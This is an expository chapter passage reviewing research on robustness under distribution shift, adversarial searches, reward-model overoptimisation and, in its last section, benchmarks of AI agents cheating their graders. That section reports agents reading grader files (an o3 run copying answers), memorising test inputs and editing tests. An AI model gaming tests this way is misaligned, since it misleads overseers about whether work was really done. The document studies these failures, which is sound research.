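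## Tests with altered tasks and with inputs chosen to cause failure

Most of the tests described so far used data gathered from a different place or in a different style. Researchers also look for weaknesses more deliberately, either by changing a familiar task so that remembering common text no longer helps or by searching for inputs on which a model fails.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar answers

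Language models have trained on so much text that an ordinary test question may closely resemble something in it. To avoid this problem, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the reasoning in a task but changed its assumptions. In base 9, for example, 27 + 45 is 73 instead of 72, but the method of adding and carrying is the same. A model that has learned it should do about as well in either base. The researchers also asked a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model understood the new rule. Across 11 such tasks, GPT-4 and three other models mostly scored above chance on the altered versions but consistently below their scores on the usual ones.

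McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that pretraining to predict the next word would make GPT-4 favour probable text, so it would do better when the correct answer was probable, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

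GPT-4 also did worse on rarer versions of a task. It scored 42% at translating into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% with a rare form. A cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet is over 100 times more common online than one that moves them 12 places. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13.

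A rough calculation shows how a model can make such a fluent mistake. Suppose it has decoded the letters imperfectly, and they favour the right sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more probable as English, multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 10 to 1 for the wrong sentence. This is a good guess by the standard of the pretraining loss, because the probable reading is the right one on most web text, but it doesn't help the person who wants the message decoded.

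The third set of tests used school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. In another version, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

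| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. One of the two altered columns supports this much more strongly than the other.

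### Drops that have shrunk or vanished

Changing the names and numbers in problems made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score, even in 2024. For weaker models, it is unclear how much of the drop in scores is real. Mirzadeh and colleagues called most of the drops statistically significant, but they treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. They acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the two-sample test that critics prefer.

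Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-evaluated 20 open-weight models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and only 8 showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, so part of any drop may come from harder arithmetic. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every recent model tested still scored lower on the altered problems than on the originals, but slightly harder arithmetic would produce that pattern too.

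Reasoning models have also closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model scored about the same on the common and rare forms of all five tasks they compared. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

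Scores so close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. o1 was substantially better at sorting a list into alphabetical order than into reverse order when every word began with the letter i. It also did better with the common cipher than the rare one when the message was less probable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used far more steps on the rare form of a task.

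Models can now also read a single fact from a table when it contradicts what they learned in training. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests models on ordinary database tables and on tables containing counterfactual values. On questions that require reading one cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both kinds of table, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored only 1.64 points lower on the counterfactual ones.

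### Drops that persist

The gap returns when a question about the altered tables takes several steps. GPT-5.4-Mini lost 10.13 points on questions of intermediate difficulty and 18.92 on the hardest, where it fell from 77.03% to 58.11%. It lost nothing on single cells, so the trouble seems to come from combining the unfamiliar values rather than reading them. This is a small version of the model, and larger ones may lose less.

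Training o1 to reason gave it a second objective and improved its performance. Like earlier models, though, it was still sensitive to the probability of the answer, an effect of pretraining. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4. The gap was larger for o1 in percentage points (45 compared with 38), but o1's lowest accuracy was about half its highest, while GPT-4's was only about a quarter. McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model still generates its reasoning as text and so may drift towards probable wording, or it may be biased towards lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

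Adding irrelevant clauses to math problems lowered o1-preview's accuracy by about 15 points and GPT-4o's by about 32. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, but this did not restore the stronger models' accuracy. They suggest that the models had trained on problems that contain only necessary information. If so, the models learned to use every number in a problem, a rule that works for almost all school mathematics. Training on more web text of the same kind would reinforce this rule.

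Some of these problems could mislead a person too. In one, the task is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer counts the donated items, but a reader could reasonably leave them out. The models tested were released in 2024, so these results don't show how current reasoning models handle such distractions.

The largest recent drop is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) takes 80 problems that models solve completely in mainstream languages and asks for solutions in five languages that are between 340 and 60,000 times rarer than Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. The best accuracy was 11.2%, and adding worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points. However, the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose (programs in Whitespace consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks), so a skilled programmer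 would also find the problems much harder. The result shows that competence in Python carries over poorly to such languages, but the 89-point drop overstates the effect of unfamiliarity.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates two kinds of "what if" question about computer programs. In the easier kind, the model works out what a program would do after a stated change. In the harder kind, it must first use what the program did to infer something hidden. For example, if a program adds a secret number to its input and an input of 3 gave 10, the model must infer that the secret number is 7 to work out that an input of 5 would have given 12. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the easier kind but scored less than half on the harder kind. Because the harder questions involve an extra step, this drop also doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

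Newer models still make mistakes on open-ended questions of this sort. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six systems on the consequences of imagined changes to the world, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. All six were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Because the scores cover only altered questions, they don't measure how much the alterations reduced accuracy.

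So superficial changes to a task have largely stopped lowering strong models' performance, but changes that a model must carry through several steps still lower it. The image experiments showed a similar contrast between sketches and doodles.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

In all of these tests, researchers choose the alterations in advance and report the share of questions a model gets right. This measures average-case robustness. Worst-case robustness is the share of questions a model gets right even when someone searches for the version most likely to make it fail. The two can be written as

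average-case accuracy = E[c(x)]

worst-case accuracy = E[min c(x′)], with the minimum over all x′ in N(x).

Here c(x) is 1 if the model answers input x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over inputs. N(x) is a set of variants of x that a person would answer in the same way, such as the same photograph with slightly different lighting. A single failure in N(x) makes the minimum 0.

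The difference between average-case and worst-case accuracy is large when there are many variants. Suppose a model fails on one variant in 1,000, independently of the others, so its average-case accuracy is 99.9%. If each question has 10,000 variants, the chance that the model gets them all right, which is its worst-case accuracy, is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. If better training data cut its failures to one in 10,000, worst-case accuracy would rise to about 37%. But with a million variants per question, it would again be practically zero.

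Real failures are not independent, and a search doesn't need to try every variant if it can measure which changes bring the model closer to a mistake. The calculation still shows why wider data can raise average-case robustness without doing much for the worst case. Training on more kinds of images and text makes failures rarer, but a search succeeds if it finds just one. The pretraining loss is also an average over examples, so an error on an input that almost never occurs on the web barely affects the loss, and training does little to correct it.

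CLIP, for example, may classify a picture of a cat as a dog if someone puts the word "dog" on it. Goh and colleagues described this weakness in 2021, and Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that it persists. They examined which parts of a picture influenced CLIP's answer and saw the influence shift from the object to the writing.

Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or a book cover. Reading these words therefore lowers CLIP's loss during training. It usually helps with ordinary photographs too, because the text in them rarely names the wrong object. It becomes harmful only when someone chooses a label to mislead, such as "dog" on a cat. CLIP probably learned to read, and so acquired this weakness, because its training data was broad. Reading would have been less useful to a classifier trained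 only on labelled photographs.

### Model size and worst-case robustness

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models are harder to fool. The researchers took two families of pretrained models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion), and fine-tuned them for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They then ran automated searches for changes to the text that would turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one without changing the true answer. They measured the share of initially correct answers that a search overturned.

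Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, one search for inputs that cause errors overturned nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers and fewer than 20% of the largest one's. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The smallest and largest Pythia models had almost the same ordinary accuracy on spam, 98% and 99%, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how easily a search could fool either model.

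The amount of searching had a much more regular effect. For every model size, the more computation Howe and colleagues spent on a search, the more answers it overturned. A model that withstands one search may therefore fail against a longer one.

Adversarial training, in which a model also trains on the inputs that fooled it, worked better than size alone. On several tasks, five rounds cut the searches' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They were also fooled less often when a search changed a slightly different part of the text than in training. When the change differed more from those in training, no model size gave reliable protection. Like other training, adversarial training helps most with inputs close to those it included.

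Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used for attack and defence. For a model of fixed size, the computation needed to fool it 2% of the time grew more slowly than the computation used for adversarial training. For example, if the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, a defender who used four times as much would only force the attacker to use twice as much. The attacker had the advantage at every model size they studied, but the advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, the defender would eventually gain the advantage.

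These results are limited evidence about pretraining for two reasons. First, the experiments varied the size of models within a family, not the breadth of their training data, and Howe and colleagues cite earlier research on images in which more unlabelled pretraining data improved worst-case robustness. Second, nearly all their models were classifiers. In their one test with text-generating models, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at continuing to refuse harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to safety training that the classifiers had not received.

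### Multimodal models

When a model accepts both images and text, a search for inputs that cause failure can alter either. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, on questions about pictures. Small changes to the pictures, chosen to cause mistakes, lowered the accuracy of both. Llama was less accurate on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell less, especially when the changes were larger. Fox and colleagues infer that robustness does not necessarily follow benchmark performance. However, Llama also had fewer correct answers to lose, which is the kind of problem that effective robustness was meant to solve.

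The 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues asked whether protection against one kind of difficult input carries over to others. It covered 22 models, including ordinary CLIP, versions of CLIP with adversarial training against small changes to images, and SigLIP2, a newer family of models that also learned from images and captions. The researchers tested them on classifying pictures, outlining objects and answering questions. The difficult inputs were of three kinds:

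- photographs with misleading writing, either on a physical label or added digitally
- ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that an older network misclassified
- generated pictures of animals in conditions, such as fog, that the researchers had selected because they caused errors

The adversarially trained versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these cases. They scored 31.6% on photographs with physical labels and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable to CLIP's. Ordinary CLIP also did poorly on the generated animals, scoring 38.25%. SigLIP2 was the most robust overall.

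The audit shows that the adversarial training gave only narrow protection and worsened performance elsewhere. It doesn't show that the training failed at its purpose, because it didn't test the small image changes the training was meant to resist. The decline elsewhere resembles what happened when developers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, and the cause may be similar, since adversarial training is also fine-tuning on a narrower objective.

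SigLIP2's results are a reason to doubt that these weaknesses are permanent. Jia and colleagues suggest that more diverse or better-targeted training data may explain its lead, but SigLIP2 also uses a different loss function from CLIP, and the audit did not separate the effects of the two. Most of the difficult pictures came from existing test sets, so a search aimed at SigLIP2 could find failures that these sets do not contain.

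### Why worst cases matter for a fixed objective

Worst-case robustness may sound like a concern only for systems with human attackers. But a system that optimises a learned objective carries out a similar search, without anyone intending harm. A reward model gives each answer y a score that consists of its true quality and an error:

score(y) = quality(y) + error(y).

An optimiser can raise scores by improving answers or by finding ones that the reward model overrates, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

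Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model scores 999 of them correctly and one 5 points too high. Its average error is 0.005 points, and a check of randomly chosen answers would probably miss the mistake. But an optimiser that tries all 1,000 and keeps the highest-scoring one will always choose the overrated answer. The largest overestimate the optimiser can reach therefore matters more than the reward model's average error.

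Howe and colleagues derived two of their tasks from human comparisons of chatbot replies, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Both tasks are close to what a reward model does. Before any search for inputs that would fool them, the smallest and largest models in each family were right only 59% to 71% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat harder to fool about harmlessness, but there was no clear benefit for helpfulness.

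An optimiser in training usually has less freedom than an attacker. It starts from a pretrained model that writes ordinary text, and developers can penalise it for moving far from that starting point, so it may never reach the strangest inputs that fool a reward model. Pretraining can also make the reward model more accurate, which leaves fewer overrated answers to find. These limits may not be enough if the system optimises hard, because a longer search can find errors even when they are rarer.

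## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward

To measure how hard a system can optimise a reward model before the model's errors outweigh the gains, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers. Collecting that many human judgements is too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

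This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Given two answers to the same request, it always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons and used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

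The experiments started from pretrained models of the GPT-3 family. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb, so broad pretraining did not prevent overoptimisation here.

### The shape of the curve

The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to update the language model itself.

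In both cases they measured how far the optimised system had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, it depends only on the number of samples:

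KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The score is defined as zero for the starting model. The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

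An invented example shows what the formula implies. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25, so that R = d − 0.25d². The slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the gold score peaks at 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. The score is back at zero when d = 4. Now suppose that a better proxy halves β:

| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
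|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With the better proxy, the score peaks twice as high, at d = 4, but it still falls after that and returns to zero at d = 8. Reaching d = 4 takes about 24 million samples. Few developers would sample that many answers to one question, so a moderately better proxy can keep best-of-n from reaching the decline in practice.

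Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Its formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times farther out. However, distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning reached the same scores as best-of-n at a much larger KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked similar.

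### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. More comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not.

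The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

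Penalising KL divergence, the usual way to keep a model close to its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any distance from that point, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is ordinary selection of noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero, then the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score s is

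s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score would never fall. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers might always be better in the reward model's training data, so the model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them. On this explanation, β measures how badly the reward model handles answers unlike those it trained on, and larger reward models handle such answers better.

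### Limits of a synthetic gold standard

One question from the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

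Most people would say that the sponge is the right answer, yet the gold model scored the pothole higher. Gao and colleagues point out that results for single questions are noisy, but the example shows a problem with the design. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it can't detect that model's mistakes. The researchers name this as their main limitation, because a mismatch between labels and what people actually want is another source of overoptimisation.

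The gold and proxy models are also closely related and may share errors. An answer that both wrongly score highly would count as an improvement, so the decline might begin earlier with human judges than the curves suggest. The gold score is expressed in standard deviations and does not measure harm, so a drop of one standard deviation could mean that answers have become either long-winded or dangerous.

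### When a proxy can be exploited at all

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved the theorem on unhackable rewards from the opening section. They illustrated it with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns a point only for cleaning the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot earns one point for the attic and one for the bedroom, no plan can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true value.

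That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which gives 0.5 points on the proxy and 1.5 in true value. Another ignores the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, which gives 0.6 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner. Language models sample their words at random, so they are closer to this case. The theorem also holds when the comparison includes only policies with near-optimal proxy scores.

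Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, including pairs that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition: hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below a base policy's. In the invented best-of-n example with β = 0.25, overoptimisation begins at 150 samples, but hacking by this looser definition would begin only at about 24 million.

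Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can make an imperfect proxy safe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Like the reward model's score in the previous section, their proxy reward U is the sum of true quality V and error X, and training maximises

E[U] − λ · KL,

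where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose that the starting model gives an answer overrated by 100 points once in 10,000 attempts. Raising this to once in 100 adds about one point to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.036 from the starting model. Suppose it also gives an answer overrated by 10,000 points once in 100 million attempts. Raising this to once in 10,000 also adds about one point, but produces a divergence of only about 0.0008. If the pattern continues, the same gain requires less and less divergence as the errors get larger. The model can then get a very high reward while staying almost identical to the starting model, even though its answers are on average no better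 than before.

If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for highly rewarded strings of tokens. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of more than 13, a very small gain for such a large divergence. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they looked at the distribution of rewards rather than of errors.

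If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of answer quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think it occurred because error and quality are not independent, and the features a reward model overrates tend to make answers worse. Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality are enough to cause a decline if they are concentrated in mediocre answers, because the highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

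### More capable agents

Before these experiments on language models, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents trained in simulators. The paper tested nine imperfect rewards across four environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, optimising the imperfect reward lowered the true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly as networks grew.

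In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed it slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left the passengers on the slip road stuck. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer checking the correlation would have seen little cause for concern.

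Greater capability sometimes improved results. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks did better on both this reward and the game's own score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that capability reduced exploitation in one language-model experiment. A model could earn reward by claiming that a statement was derivable, whether or not it was, or by refuting it with a certificate that a program could check. Models that were better at producing certificates falsely claimed derivability less often.

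A more capable system can find more ways to exploit a reward, but it is also more likely to succeed at the intended task. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much more reward the exploit gives. The agents in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation got more reward for blocking the road than for merging well, and better driving skills would not have changed that.

### Current reward models

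Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3 models, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons M can support. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers are normally distributed, the largest possible gain is roughly

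σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Raising K beyond ln(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the largest possible gain only slowly. To double that gain, ln(pM) has to quadruple, so if pM starts at 1,000, it would have to reach a trillion. Developers can therefore optimise somewhat harder after collecting more comparisons, but they can't expect to solve the problem by collecting more.

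In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from a survey that many current reward models, especially those that output only a score, still generalise unreliably to new subjects, difficulty levels and styles of reasoning. They add that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may not reflect how useful it is when a system optimises against it.

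Models that check answers against a written list of criteria show the same partial improvement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak checker, which agreed with a panel of reference models in 76% to 82% of cases, with a strong one, which agreed in 92%. It found less exploitation with the strong checker, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that checker newly marked as satisfied.

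Several other remedies slow overoptimisation:

- **Retraining the reward model.** New human judgements on the system's latest answers bring those answers back into the training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add βd · ln k to the final gold score, so going from 10 rounds to 100 helps only as much as going from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains.
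- **Combining reward models or choosing cautiously.** According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), groups of reward models reduce some kinds of overoptimisation, and other researchers have proposed selection rules that distrust very high scores.
- **Changing how the reward model learns.** *APLOT* (2025) reports that its reward model kept raising the gold score over the whole range of KL divergence tested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 samples. The standard one had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores, and a modified version did best.

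A gold score that rises throughout a test could still peak under further optimisation. In the invented example, the better proxy's gold score is still rising at 405 samples and at 60,000. These tests show that the new methods move the peak, which may be enough for a developer using best-of-n.

Training a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. The same survey describes similar declines when these methods move the model far from its starting point.

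### Rewards checked by programs

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. This removes the reward model's errors but introduces the program's own. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of rewards from such programs and of language models used as judges, and found that the kind of error mattered more than how often it occurred.

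If the checker accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of right ones, purely at random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

If 10% of wrong answers are accepted and 20% of right ones are rejected, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance of wrong rewards varies between models.

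Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with checkers that wrongly accepted answers containing certain wordings. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", but levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause similar damage. The harm depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training.

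Pretraining could help or hurt by changing that starting frequency. A pretrained model seldom produces meaningless strings, so training may never reinforce them, even if a checker accepts them. But it does produce stock phrases. In another study in the review, a language model judge tended to approve answers with generic openings. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

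Exploits also spread from one prompt to another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same kind of false acceptance worked across many prompts, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A model's ability to apply what it learns on one prompt to others therefore helps exploits spread as well as correct lessons.

Checkers that accept wrong answers don't always cause harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate tests changed by only 0.20. The reward was inflated, but the model didn't get worse. Some AI agents deliberately exploit tests when they can edit files or read the grading code, which is a more serious problem than a checker accepting an occasional wrong answer.

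### What the experiments say about premises 1 and 3

In gold-and-proxy experiments, the researchers create the proxy themselves, so premise 1, that the objective is a proxy for what the designers want, is true by design. The experiments therefore can't show how often real objectives are wrong. They do show how much harm a small mismatch causes under optimisation, and they give some reason to think that better reward models reduce that harm. None of these studies compared pretrained reward models with otherwise similar ones trained from scratch, so how much of the improvement comes from pretraining is unknown. Gao and colleagues varied model size within one family, which is different from varying the breadth of training data.

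The evidence bears more directly on premise 3, that use or strong optimisation takes a system outside its training conditions. Best-of-n sampling keeps the requests and users the same but picks unusual answers. The optimiser causes this shift, so it can still affect a model that handles sketches, new subjects or unfamiliar users well. Pretraining did not prevent the shift in any of the language-model experiments where the gold score fell.

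However, the gold score rose before it fell, often well above its starting level. A fixed, imperfect reward was therefore useful up to a point, and developers can choose how hard to optimise. But the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so they need some other measure of quality to know when to stop.

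## Whether AI agents cheat their graders, in benchmarks and in practice

A language model that just writes text can exploit a grader only through its answers. AI agents can also run programs, open files and sometimes edit the tests that score them. This gives them many more opportunities for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built benchmarks to measure how often agents do this.

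### Telling a cheat from a mistake

When a faulty program passes its tests, the agent that wrote it may have cheated or just made a mistake. The benchmarks differ in how they separate the two, so their cheating rates don't measure quite the same thing.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compare two sets of tests. Their agents build 30 pieces of software from written specifications, ranging from a small program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents can see and run one set of tests, which checks features one at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden test needs both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two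 pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, since the specification already requires the features to work in combination. This is too strict, because a programmer who checked each feature separately could honestly write code that fails when the features are combined. The gap therefore includes honest bugs as well as obvious cheats, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

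*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines agents' actions rather than their outputs. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and piecing together damaged files. Software records every command and every file an agent opens, and fixed rules flag suspicious actions. In one task, an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which properly takes about eight steps. A run of OpenAI's o3 model instead found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. Thaman scores correctness separately, so this run counted as both correct and a hack. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed hacks.

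In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) give agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder with the tests, which the agents can read and edit. The researchers look for cheating using hidden tests, a check for edited files and language models as judges, and a person reviews the suspicious cases. Hidden tests alone were unreliable. Some honest programs failed one because they missed an edge case, and three partial solutions by one agent passed them all. Both kinds of error could also affect SpecBench.

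In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this uncertainty by planting the hacks themselves. Their agents play text games such as Wordle and can browse a mock file system that contains, for example, the hidden answer or the game's source code with a bug in it. The software detects hacks automatically. However, the definition of a hack is broad, because opening the file with the answer counts even if the agent doesn't use the answer.

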